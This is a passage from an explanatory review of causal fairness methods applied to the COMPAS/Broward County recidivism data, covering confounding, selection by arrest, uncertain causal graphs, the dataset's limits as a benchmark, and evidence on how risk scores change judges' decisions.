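| Penalty for direct effects only | 64% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Fair tuning, weak second penalty | 65% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Fair tuning, strong second penalty | 66% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The second row shows that simply suppressing protected attributes also changes the model's weights for priors and charge degree, which make up for the lost information. In simulated data where the correct weights were −1, 1 and 1, forcing the first to zero reduced the other two to about 0.5. In the Broward data, fair tuning avoids most of this distortion without any further loss of accuracy.

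The constraints lower AUC by about 0.06 in every model. Most of that drop probably comes from age, one of the strongest predictors of rearrest, since the 2024 study found that removing only the direct effect of race barely lowered AUC.

### How much of rearrest do race, age and sex explain?

Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, do not divide paths into fair and unfair. They use causal ANOVA (analysis of variance) to measure how much a variable matters through all its causal paths together. They simulate a defendant from the graph, draw a new race at random, let priors and charge degree change accordingly, and keep all other chance factors the same. The score for race is

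variance of the change in outcome / (2 × variance of the outcome)

A score of 0 means the new race never changes the outcome, and 1 means it changes the outcome as much as drawing a whole new person would. For rearrest, a score of 5% means the outcome changes for about 2.5% of simulated defendants.

| Version | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Without charge degree | 13.2% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
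| Without prior offences | 7.9% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| Full graph, linear models | 3.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Age ranks first in every version, as Xiong and Gao stress, but the sizes of the scores are far less stable. With the same graph and data, replacing their flexible models with linear ones shrinks the score for race to less than a tenth of its original value. The 5% figure is therefore a poor basis for any claim about how much race matters.

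When they analysed each age group separately, the score for race rose from 3.5% among defendants under 25 to 10.0% among those over 45, while the score for sex fell from 10.3% to 2.6%. Their graph has no two-headed arrow between race and age or sex, so their simulation draws race independently of both. The results therefore cannot include the spurious part of the racial gap, which Plečko and Bareinboim estimate at about 3 points.

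### Who decides which paths are fair?

| Study | Permitted | Forbidden | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiappa and Isaac (2019) | No path from race | Direct path, path through prior arrests | The researchers, citing work on policing |
| Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) | Spurious | Direct, indirect | An imaginary court |
| Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) | Indirect | Direct, spurious | An imaginary ProPublica team |
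| Edström and colleagues (2026) | Paths through priors and charge degree | Direct effects of race, sex and age | The researchers |

Every study in the table forbids a direct effect of race. The studies disagree about the effect through the criminal record, which is the path whose removal reduces predictive accuracy most. Plečko and Bareinboim took opposite positions in two studies that used the same graph and data. In their 2023 example, a hypothetical court let a tool use age and sex but not the record, a choice they call arbitrary. In their 2024 example, a hypothetical team proposed a tool that kept the effect of race through the record and removed the effect through age and sex. No real court has made either ruling.

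The data cannot determine which causal paths are unfair. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) treats this as a choice that depends on ethical standards and the setting. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a fitness test that men pass more often than women, which may be a fair requirement for construction work but not for accounting.

Chiappa and Isaac show that whether a causal path is unfair can depend on whose responsibility is in question. If women apply more often to university departments that reject most applicants, the university may be treating them fairly even if society unfairly steered them towards those departments. If the university cut places in a department because women chose it, the path from gender through department choice to admission would be unfair on the university's part too.

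They also mention that a path can be partly fair, but set the possibility aside for simplicity. The path through prior offences is probably partly fair, because a long record reflects both what a person did and how closely police were watching. A graph with a single arrow from race to priors combines these two influences, so an analysis that uses it cannot treat one as fair and the other as unfair.

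## How far can those causal graphs be trusted?

A finding such as "race has a direct effect of 6 points on the score" depends on the graph behind it. Chiappa and Isaac acknowledge that they left aside how hard it is to make reasonable assumptions about a graph's structure. Xiong and Gao do not claim that their graph captures every social or legal mechanism. For the Broward data, the usual graph needs these assumptions:

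- **No hidden common causes.** Nothing outside the graph affects two of its variables, apart from whatever links race with age and sex. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) describes the benefit: adjusting for the recorded confounders then blocks every non-causal path.
- **Correct arrows.** Each arrow runs the right way, and none is missing.
- **No selection by the process under study.** People did not enter the file because of a combination of their race and their conduct.

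### Hidden common causes

The Broward files do not record neighbourhood, poverty or police presence. An invented example shows the damage that one such gap can do. Suppose police patrol some neighbourhoods heavily and others lightly, and half of each racial group lives in each kind. The chance of rearrest is 60% under heavy patrols and 30% under light ones, whatever a person's race or record. Race and patrols both affect who has a criminal record:

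| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Have a record, heavy patrols | 90% | 50% |
| Have a record, light patrols | 50% | 10% |
| Rearrest rate, people with a record | 49% | 55% |
| Rearrest rate, people without a record | 35% | 41% |
| Rearrest rate, everyone | 45% | 45% |

Among people with a record, white people are rearrested more often, because a white person with a record probably comes from a heavily patrolled neighbourhood. A researcher who used the standard graph and had no data on patrols would estimate that being Black lowers the risk of rearrest by 5.7 points directly and raises it by 5.7 points through the record, when both true effects are zero.

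Changing the statistical method does not let researchers adjust for facts that nobody recorded. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report racial bias in COMPAS using three causal methods. One of them, a "causal forest", estimates the average effect of race from many decision trees. It can handle complicated relationships, but only between recorded facts.

### Selection by arrest

Everyone in the Broward data is there because police arrested them. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people behave identically, with 100 serious offenders and 400 minor offenders in each. Police arrest every serious offender. They also arrest every minor offender in the Black group, but only a quarter of those in the white group. Judges then detain Black defendants more often than white defendants who did the same thing:

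| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Serious offenders detained | 60 of 100 (60%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Minor offenders detained | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All arrested people detained | 70 of 200 (35%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |

The bottom row makes the judges look more lenient towards Black defendants. A researcher who knew what each person had done could correct the comparison, but not if the file lists the same charge for serious and minor conduct. The file also doesn't show the unequal policing, because it leaves out the 300 white minor offenders whom police left alone.

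In Broward the distortion could run in either direction, because the racial bias in arrests may differ between drug offences and violence.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, showed that most of the usual causal models assume that the protected attribute shares no cause with any other variable and that the hidden factors are independent of one another. Together, these assumptions treat the attribute like a treatment in a randomised trial. They imply that if the Black defendants in the COMPAS dataset had been white, they would on average look just like the white defendants in it.

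That is false in the example above. If the 400 Black minor offenders had been white, police would have arrested only 100 of them. In the model's counterfactual, all 400 instead become typical white defendants, half of whom are serious offenders.

According to Fawkes and colleagues, the assumption is safe if the data cover the whole population or a random sample of it. Otherwise, it holds only if the effects of selection happen to cancel out exactly. A dataset of arrested people covers neither the whole population nor a random sample, and there is no reason to expect the selection effects to cancel out.

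They also devised a test that can disprove the assumption, and applied it to the Adult census dataset with sex as the protected attribute. Women are 0.475 times as likely as men to be in that dataset, but its rules include every woman in the census with certain hours and earnings. For the assumption to hold, such a woman would have to be 1/0.475, or 2.1, times as likely to be included had she been born male, which is impossible because her chance is already 100%.

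They did not run the test on COMPAS, and they left race out of the proof because they found the comparison with a trial even less believable for race. If the assumption fails, a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to the model guarantees only that both groups receive the same distribution of predictions. Plečko and Bareinboim relax the assumption by adding a two-headed arrow between race and age, but their method still needs it to hold among people of the same age and sex.

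### Different graphs for the same data

Researchers disagree on how race and age are related. Plečko and Bareinboim link them without saying that either causes the other. Xiong and Gao draw no link between them. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) has an arrow from race to age, which makes age a mediator, but it does not present the result as a causal effect of race. Edström and colleagues treat age itself as a protected attribute.

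In the linear score from the previous section, the age difference accounts for 0.40 of the 1.44-point gap between groups. That 0.40 is spurious if race and age are merely associated, but it counts as part of the effect of race if the graph has an arrow from race to age. Race cannot change anyone's date of birth, so the arrow makes sense only as shorthand for how people enter the dataset, for example if police arrest Black people at younger ages.

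Agreement between papers can also be misleading, because some papers copy their graphs from others. *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) takes its COMPAS graph from a paper about fairadapt, a software package that Plečko helped write. It reports a total effect of race on rearrest of 0.24, of which 0.21 is indirect. These figures measure how differently a neural network rated the two groups, not percentage points of rearrest, so they cannot be compared with Plečko and Bareinboim's estimates.

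In *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, Duong, Li and Xu (2023) tried two rival graphs on the same Broward data. For each graph, they inferred hidden traits that race and sex do not affect, then predicted rearrest from those traits. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people who were rearrested and the accuracy for people who were not, so guessing scores 50%.

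| Information used | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 66% | 67% |
| Hidden traits, graph 1 | 50% | 53% |
| Hidden traits, graph 2 | 62% | 57% |

With logistic regression, counterfactual fairness removes all predictive power under one graph and lowers performance by about four points under the other. Duong and colleagues point out that the true graph is unknown.

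### Learning the graph from the data

Instead of drawing a graph, a researcher can have an algorithm search for one that fits the patterns of independence in the data. But several graphs can produce the same pattern. If A and C are unrelated among people with the same value of B, the graph could be A → B → C or C → B → A, or B could cause both. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that three such algorithms often failed to identify a single graph for the ten variables of the Adult data.

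Learned graphs can also miss most of the links. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares learned graphs for heart failure data with a benchmark graph. Two standard algorithms, PC and FCI (Fast Causal Inference), returned the same links and found only 7 of the 27 in the benchmark. The direct effect of the protected attribute was −6.9% under the benchmark and +3.2% under the FCI graph, though neither differed clearly from zero.

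Partial identification expresses such uncertainty as a range. The researcher calculates the effect in every causal model that fits both the data and the stated assumptions, then reports the range of results, which can be too wide to be useful. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to common group fairness measures on 14 datasets. They found that realistic problems, such as biased labels and selected samples, can leave a measure almost uninformative.

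Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, applied causal discovery to the COMPAS score itself. They ran FCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and ruled out impossible arrows, such as one from prior offences to race. They then sampled thousands of models that fit the data and reported the range covering 95% of the results. The method can average over several graphs, but for COMPAS they used only one graph for each protected attribute.

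In the data, Black defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than everyone else to have a score above 5. The graph for race has no causal path from race to the score, either directly or through prior offences, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by construction. The spurious effect is between 23.5 and 27.7 percentage points.

This range is narrow because two of the three parts are fixed at zero, so the third has to equal the whole gap. The range therefore reflects uncertainty about the size of the gap, not about its causes. The graph for race also leaves out age, which strongly affects the score and differs between the groups. For the other attributes, the graph allows more paths and the ranges are much wider. The direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high score is between −23.5 and +0.1 points, and the indirect effect of being male is between −5.8 and +17.4 points.

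This graph implies that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, as Kusner and colleagues define it. Rho and colleagues still consider the spurious effect unfair, because an algorithm might be given or infer a defendant's zip code, which could lead it to discriminate against Black defendants. But in a 2023 study that shares an author with this one, Plečko and Bareinboim attributed more than three-quarters of the racial gap in Northpointe's predictions to direct or indirect effects of race. The two studies define the groups and a high score differently, but that is unlikely to explain why the 2023 study attributes most of the gap to race and the other attributes none of it.

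Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, kept many graphs instead of choosing one. They drew 100 random resamples of the Broward training data, ran a search algorithm on each, and listed every graph that fit. They got 1,061 graphs without any restrictions, and 352 when they put race, age and sex before all the other variables and banned links among those three.

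They then trained three models to predict rearrest without using race, and used each graph to work out what a defendant's record would have been if they had belonged to the other group. The table gives the share of predictions that changed under the restricted graphs, with 95% ranges in brackets:

| Model | White to Black: "no new arrest" becomes "new arrest" | Black to white: "new arrest" becomes "no new arrest" |
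|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7–42.3) | 37.2% (36.7–37.3) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8–28.8) | 28.2% (28.2–28.2) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5–29.1) | 39.1% (37.4–41.7) |

Valério and colleagues conclude with high confidence that these models are biased. But all 352 graphs put race first, and the method assumes no hidden causes and no selection. In a linear model, most of the graphs must then shift a person's record by roughly the average difference between the groups, whichever way the other arrows point. The narrow ranges therefore reflect a shared assumption and are not evidence that it is true. The restrictions also made the graphs agree more overall but disagree more about what race affects.

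The racial gap in COMPAS scores appears whichever causal graph a researcher uses, but the estimate of how much of that gap race causes changes with the graph. Valério and colleagues' result does not show which estimate is right, because they tested their own models and not the COMPAS score.

### Can race be a cause at all?

Some scholars think the question can't be answered with any causal graph, however good. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to treating race as a variable that can be changed while the rest of a person's life stays fixed. On the view most common in the social sciences, race is a social category bound up with differences in neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by police, so it is unclear what it would mean to change a Black defendant's race but keep those the same.

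In their 2022 paper, Fawkes and colleagues describe a problem with each of two definitions of race. If race includes its social history, it is unclear what changing race alone would mean. If race is only a trait that a child has at birth, the change is clearer, but hidden common causes again link race to family education, wealth and neighbourhood, which the child's race did not cause. Kusner and colleagues suggested adding the parents' race to the graph, but the same problem then applies to the parents' race.

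One reply is to study the *perception* of race. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) mentions experiments that change the name on a job application or hide a person's appearance from the decision-maker. These give "changing race" a definite meaning. They are better suited to studying decisions by police officers or judges than COMPAS scores. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so changing the recorded race would not change the score. The same idea could help show whether perceived race affected the arrests in a defendant's record.

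Another reply, associated with the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, is to treat race as a "bundle of sticks", meaning a set of separate components, and study one component at a time. For example, researchers can ask how a person's record would differ if they lived in a neighbourhood with fewer police patrols. That question is easier to answer and more useful for policy, but the answer is not the total effect of race that counterfactual fairness requires.

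### Can a causally fair rule make everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan and colleagues ask what happens when an institution follows a causal graph, setting aside whether the graph is right. Their example is a college with a fixed number of places and 100,000 imaginary applicants. In it, race affects educational opportunities, which affect preparation and test scores. The college sees only each applicant's race and test score.

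Under counterfactual fairness, this college has to admit by lottery. Suppose the applicant most likely to be admitted has a 40% chance. Had her race been different, she could have had any test score, so her counterpart could be any applicant in the other group. Fairness requires the average chance of those possible counterparts to be 40% too. Nobody has more than a 40% chance, so every applicant in the other group must have exactly that. Everyone in her own group has counterparts among those applicants, so they must all have a 40% chance as well.

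If race did not affect age and the college also knew applicants' ages, it could select by age but still not by test score. Similarly, a court deciding bail could consider a defendant's age and sex but not their criminal record.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also proved a broader result for several causal definitions of fairness, including path-specific fairness. For almost every possible distribution of the data, if an admissions rule satisfies one of these definitions, some other rule with the same number of places would produce both more graduates and a more diverse class. The first rule is "worse for everyone" in the sense that every decision-maker who values graduation and has a neutral or positive view of diversity would prefer the other, not in the sense that every applicant loses.

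The lottery result has exceptions. If race changed everyone's test score by the same amount, the college could set group cutoffs that differed by that amount. The linear score in the previous section is an example, since race adds 1.8 priors to everyone's record. The result also does not cover definitions that compare averages over broad groups instead of people with identical records, although rules that meet those definitions are still usually worse in the sense above.

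A defender of causal fairness can also reject the standard used in the proof to compare rules. Someone who thinks it wrong to jail a person because of the effects of past discrimination may accept more crime to avoid it, just as someone may oppose torture even if it works. That defence is weaker if the alternative rule would also jail fewer people from the group that suffered the discrimination. But the most efficient rules in the proof generally set a separate threshold for each group, which a court barred from considering race could not do.

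## Is the COMPAS dataset a sound benchmark for fairness methods?

Most researchers who use the Broward data use it to test a general method they have devised for making predictions fairer, not to study COMPAS or bail. A dataset that many papers use in this way is a benchmark. A good benchmark lets readers tell which of two methods is better, and gives some reason to expect that method to be better in practice too.

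### A typical experiment

Researchers usually load the two-year file, apply ProPublica's filters and keep only the Black and white defendants. They train models with and without a fairness constraint to predict a new arrest, and plot each model's accuracy against the gap it leaves between the two groups.

Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, prepared the data in this way. They used seven facts about each of 5,278 defendants: age, sex, number of priors, three counts of juvenile offences, and charge degree. They trained 18 models on 60% of the defendants and tested them on the other 2,112. Their measure of unfairness was the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of Black and white defendants whom a model expects to be arrested again. Some of their models were trained to minimise

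prediction error + η × (average predicted risk, Black − average predicted risk, white)²

A larger η puts more weight on closing the gap.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 66.3% | 22.9 points |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 66.5% | 22.2 points |
| Decision tree with three levels | 67.0% | 23.9 points |
| Logistic regression | 67.1% | 26.2 points |
| Logistic regression, η = 3 | 66.0% | 19.2 points |
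| Logistic regression, η = 10 | 63.5% | 15.0 points |
| Logistic regression, η = 30 | 61.5% | 13.1 points |
| Logistic regression, η = 100 | 57.5% | 6.4 points |

The penalty works as intended, but the smallest gap isn't obviously the best result. In the filtered file, 52% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, so a model that predicted every case correctly would have a gap of about 13 points. A model with a much smaller gap must get some cases wrong.

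A rule that predicts no new arrest for anyone has no gap and would be right for 52.9% of the people in the test set. The model with the strongest penalty has lost two-thirds of logistic regression's accuracy advantage over that rule. Kher and colleagues rate a model by its accuracy minus λ times its gap, where λ is a user-chosen weight. With λ = 1, the rule that flags nobody would score 52.9, slightly more than the best of their 18 models (52.8).

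Their own method addresses the different problem of choosing among ready-made models as cases arrive one at a time. For each model, the program keeps a range of plausible values for its accuracy and for the share of each group it flags. The program draws a random value from each range, uses the model that looks best on those draws, and then narrows the ranges based on the result. They simulated 10,000 streams of 50,000 cases each, all drawn from the same 2,112 people, so each person appears about 24 times per stream.

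That repetition gives a precise measure of how well the program chooses, but it doesn't make the models' accuracies and gaps any more certain. By a rough calculation, a test set of this size leaves a margin of error of about 2 points on each accuracy and 4 points on each gap. Comparisons between models tested on the same people are somewhat more precise, but a one-point improvement on these data is still very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

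### How common the dataset is

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* covers 558 fairness articles published between 2014 and June 2021 at seven major conferences and a range of workshops. COMPAS appears in 81 of them, about one in seven. Only Adult, a set of US census records, appears more often (118). German Credit, a set of bank loans, comes third (35). More than 100 of the 226 datasets in the survey appear only once.

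COMPAS compares well with the two main alternatives, Adult and German Credit. The usual task with Adult is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994, a prediction few people need. German Credit dates from 1973 to 1975 and uses one code for both single men and several categories of women, so researchers can't reliably recover a borrower's sex. Many papers still use sex as the protected attribute in that dataset.

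Academic publishing practices also keep the dataset in use. Bao and colleagues point out that computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where they may have less than a week to answer reviewers. If a reviewer asks for another experiment, COMPAS is the obvious choice because it is free and records race. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, later authors risk rejection if they leave it out, so they repeat even flawed experiments.

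Researchers have continued to use the COMPAS data. Farič and Bratko used them in 2025 to compare prediction models, and Edström and colleagues used them in 2026 to test a causal fairness method. In two other papers from 2026, researchers used the data for purposes further from the original one.

Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026) tested a fair ranking method in *Fair Bubble Sort*. They sorted all 7,214 people in the two-year file by decile score and treated age as the protected attribute. Their program swaps neighbours in the list until a person's position is only weakly related to age, while limiting changes to the original order. On COMPAS and three other datasets, it changed the order less than the rival methods did.

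However, Ferrara and colleagues assume that a higher score is better, as in college admissions, whereas a higher COMPAS score means a higher risk. Their assumption could suit a waiting list for a treatment programme but not a list of people to detain. They also did not use the arrest records, so their test can't measure how much predictive value the new ranking loses, even though age is one of the strongest predictors of rearrest. The task is also easier than it looks because the data have only ten possible scores. At least one pair of people in ten is therefore tied, and the version they tested has no penalty for reversing a tied pair.

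In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to write small programs that predict recidivism. They ran each program on the Broward records, changed one attribute, such as race, and ran it again. They counted a program as biased if its predictions changed for more than about 10% of the records. By this test, 82% of the programs were biased by age, 74% by sex and 7% by race.

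The test detects whether a program uses an attribute directly. COMPAS itself does not take race as an input, so it would pass the test for race despite the disparity that made the dataset famous.

### One name, many tests

Papers that report results "on COMPAS" differ in more than the version of the file:

| Study | People | Target | Inputs | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) | 3,377, Black and white | Arrest for violence within two years | Recorded facts other than race | Race |
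| Farič and Bratko (2025) | 6,150, Black and white | Any new arrest within two years | Six variables, with or without race | Race |
| Kher and colleagues (2026) | 5,278, Black and white | Any new arrest within two years | Seven variables; most models do not use race | Race |
| Ferrara and colleagues (2026) | 7,214, all races | None; they reorder the COMPAS scores | Decile score and age | Age |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 2,539 distinct records | Recidivism, predicted by rules that a language model wrote | Up to eight attributes | Age, sex and race, one at a time |

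Even the second and third rows, which have the same target and compare the same two groups, differ by 872 people, because Farič and Bratko did not apply ProPublica's filters. Chen and colleagues give the original size of the dataset as 11,001 people, which matches none of ProPublica's published files. Someone may have mistaken an ID number for a count, since ProPublica started with 11,757 people and dropped the 756 with the highest IDs, which would leave 11,001 as the highest. Chen and colleagues also removed duplicate records, which gives a profile shared by many defendants the same weight as a rare one.

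How researchers divide people by race can matter as much as the method they are testing. ProPublica's counts for the two-year file give three different gaps for exactly the same COMPAS labels:

| Groups compared | Shares labelled higher risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 59% and 35% | 24 points |
| Everyone except white defendants, and white | 52% and 35% | 17 points |
| Black, and everyone else | 59% and 32% | 26 points |

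Researchers have used all three groupings. Switching from the first to the second narrows the gap by 7 points without changing any predictions. The mildest penalty in the experiment by Kher and colleagues narrowed the gap by the same amount.

Accuracy also depends on whether researchers apply Barenstein's correction, which lowers the share of people with a new arrest. Kher and colleagues evidently did not, since 47% of the people in their test set had a new arrest.

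*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* says methods are hard to compare partly because there is no standard way to prepare the data beyond ProPublica's own steps, which do not fix all the known problems. A reader therefore can't tell which of two methods is better by comparing results from different papers. A fair comparison requires running both methods on the same people, with the same inputs and the same definition of the gap. Kher and colleagues did this for their 18 models, so their table is a sound comparison of those models on that file.

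### The objections of Bao and colleagues

Bao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using COMPAS as a general benchmark. Their first objection is that both its labels and its inputs are too inaccurate to show whether a method is fair.

The label records arrests rather than offences, so a method can remove a gap between groups in the data without removing it in reality. Suppose two groups have 50 reoffenders each, and police arrest 40 in group A and 25 in group B. In both groups, a model flags 60% of the reoffenders who are arrested and 20% of those who are not. The model treats the groups identically when measured against arrests, but it flags 26 of the 50 reoffenders in group A (52%) and 20 of the 50 in group B (40%).

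Bao and colleagues cite work by Wang, Liu and Levy showing that when label errors differ between groups, enforcing fairness on those labels can reduce both accuracy and fairness measured against the true labels. Some researchers study such errors by deliberately corrupting the COMPAS labels and treating the originals as the truth, although the originals already contain errors of the same kind.

The inputs also depend on policing and on decisions made before computer scientists saw the data, such as whether to count a past conviction for conduct that is now legal, or whether an old missed court date should ever stop counting. Either decision can change which group looks riskier.

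Their second objection is that a better metric need not lead to a better outcome in court. Suppose a method lowers many Black defendants' scores from 6 to 4, but a court detains only people who score 9 or 10. The method narrows the gap in labels without changing who goes to jail. Local policy also determines what a label means. In one study that Bao and colleagues cite, "high risk" meant a predicted chance of rearrest of 10% to 42%, depending on the tool. Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for defendants with the highest scores on the Public Safety Assessment, although the tool's guidelines rule out that use.

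The third objection concerns values. A model built only to reduce new crime favours locking people up and gives no weight to rehabilitation or the harm jail does. Using criminal records as an input means accepting the laws and police practices that produced them. Researchers who copy an earlier experiment adopt these positions, perhaps without noticing. One author had repeatedly reviewed papers that treated "high risk" as the outcome a defendant would want because the file codes it as 1. The ranking experiment by Ferrara and colleagues contains a similar mistake.

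The measurement objection is the most damaging because it applies even to a paper that makes no claim about courts. If label errors differ by race, the paper's fairness figures may be wrong. The gap between metrics and outcomes matters only when authors claim practical benefits, and it would be just as wide with perfect data. Authors could answer much of the third objection by stating and defending their choices in a few paragraphs.

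### What a COMPAS result can support

Researchers have good reasons to use COMPAS. Anyone can download the file and check a published result, which is rare for court records. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* names other merits that COMPAS shares with Adult and German Credit: the data come from real human processes, include protected attributes, and have different base rates across groups. Using such data also shows that researchers did not invent data to suit their method. The file is small enough for quick experiments, and the public dispute over COMPAS makes it easy to explain why a gap in false positives might matter. Years of scrutiny have also exposed the dataset's faults, whereas a newer one may have faults nobody has found yet.

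These merits support modest claims. An experiment on COMPAS can show that a method runs on real records, that it changes the metric it was designed to change, and how much accuracy is lost on that dataset. A single dataset can also show that something is possible, as when Marx and colleagues found that equally accurate models disagreed about many Broward defendants. Failure can be informative too, since researchers need to explain why a method can't narrow a gap on a few thousand simple records.

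COMPAS is a poor dataset for comparing the accuracy of different methods. Nearly all reasonable models reach about the same accuracy on it, and in the experiment by Kher and colleagues, a three-level decision tree did as well as gradient-boosted trees. On ACSIncome, a newer census dataset, the boosted trees were 82.2% accurate, compared with 74.7% for a three-level tree. COMPAS can't reveal such differences, so if a new method "preserves accuracy" on it, that is weak evidence that the method would do so on other datasets.

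A result on the COMPAS dataset does not by itself show that a method would make bail or sentencing fairer. Showing this would require evidence about actual offending, defendants whom judges detained, and what judges do with the predictions.

### Alternatives

Other recidivism datasets are the most obvious replacement. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists several, including Recidivism of Felons on Probation, State Court Processing Statistics and Los Angeles City Attorney's Office Records. Researchers could use them to test whether a result holds outside Broward, but they come from the same kind of system and are likely to share many of its measurement problems. Bao and colleagues note that probation and parole data also have their own distortions. Officers watch some people more closely than others, and someone sent back to jail for breaking a rule is no longer in the community, where they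 could be arrested for a new crime.

Pretrial data that record missed court dates suit research on bail decisions better, but a missed date is often misread as flight. Bao and colleagues cite surveys in which people gave work, scheduling or transport as reasons for missing court. A yes-or-no label also has the same value for someone who missed one hearing out of ten as for someone who fled. The problem with the state-court bail data is that researchers disagree about what the label means.

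Researchers testing a general fairness method may not need criminal justice data. ACSIncome has 195,665 records from California alone, so they can use it to detect much smaller differences between methods than they can with COMPAS. But predicting who earns more than $50,000 is no more useful with recent data than it was with the older Adult dataset.

Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations when a paper doesn't need real data. In a simulation, the researcher decides who offends and whom the police arrest, so they can check a method against the truth, as in the example with groups A and B. But the researcher also chooses the kind of bias, and may choose one that the method handles well. A simulation is more convincing if it covers several patterns of policing, including some in which the method fails.

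Studies designed with courts or corrections agencies come closest to answering practical questions. Agency partners, such as those Singh and Castillo had at the Catalan justice department, can explain what a field in the records means and which decisions a prediction could affect. But Bao and colleagues warn that these partnerships may take years to build, that the records are often spread across agencies that use different ID numbers, and that agreements may forbid sharing the data. Without the data, other researchers can't rerun the analysis or test another method on the same cases.

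Psychologists have partly addressed this with the Risk Assessment Guidelines for Evaluating Efficacy (RAGEE) statement, which lists 50 items that a study of a risk tool should report. The list helps readers compare studies even when they can't see the data.

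## Do risk scores change what judges decide?

A risk score affects a defendant only if a judge decides differently because of it. Suppose a tool recommends release for 60 of 100 defendants, and the judge would have released 50 of those 60 anyway. The tool can change at most ten of the 60 decisions, and if the judge follows it in half of those ten, it changes five. Even a very accurate score would make little difference in that court.

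In their research review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and what happens when judges receive its advice. A tool that predicts well does not necessarily improve judges' decisions. Judges may have information that the tool lacks, or care about aims other than preventing crime, such as punishment. They may also have settled habits. In a 1975 study that the review cites, judges setting bail said they considered many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

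A fair score can also lead to unfair decisions. If a tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants with the same risk, and judges release 75 of the Black defendants and 90 of the white defendants, the judges have added a racial gap that was not in the tool's recommendations.

### COMPAS in Broward County

In 2018, the economist Bo Cowgill studied how COMPAS affects bail by comparing Broward defendants just above and just below a cut point between risk categories. Under the composite norms in Northpointe's guide, for example, a raw score of −0.41 is low and −0.39 is medium. Two such defendants are almost alike in everything that goes into the score, so if detention jumps at the cut point, the label is probably the cause. Cowgill found that defendants just above the cut point were detained longer before trial, which suggests that judges paid attention to the categories. The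 comparison covers only people near a cut point, so it cannot show whether adopting COMPAS raised or lowered detention overall.

The choice of inputs matters more if labels affect time in jail. *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (Jabri, 2019) used Broward data from 2013 to 2016 and found that adding information about a defendant's neighbourhood barely improved prediction but substantially widened racial and economic gaps in risk scores and false positive rates.

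In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues used over ten thousand court records to study sentencing in Broward County before and after COMPAS was introduced. They used a causal graph to compare similar people in the two periods, which accounts for recorded changes in the mix of defendants. Other changes in the county's courts at the same time could also have affected sentences.

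People whom COMPAS rated low risk were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before, and people rated high risk were much more likely. Confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the racial gap widened. Both can happen even if judges treat everyone with the same label alike. Suppose that judges without scores confine 50% of Black and 45% of white defendants, and that with scores they confine 20% of everyone labelled low risk and 60% of everyone labelled higher risk. If 59% of Black and 35% of white defendants get the higher-risk label, as in the two-year file, confinement falls to 44% for Black defendants and 34% for white defendants, and the gap grows from 5 points to about 10.

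### Bail recommendations in Kentucky and Texas

Most of the other field evidence concerns tools other than COMPAS. In June 2011, Kentucky changed its law to give risk assessment a larger role in bail decisions. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the change in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). A sudden shift in decisions in June 2011 is more likely to come from the reform than from slow trends in crime or policing, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the rest of the reform.

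Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail after the reform, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose a little. After accounting for differing regional trends, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

The economist Albright examined one part of the Kentucky reform, the recommendation attached to a score. From June 2011, defendants with low or moderate scores received a recommendation for lenient bail, and those with high scores did not. Albright compared how bail changed for the two groups, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all defendants equally. A second comparison used only cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk, before and after the reform, which also removes any effect the cutoff already had.

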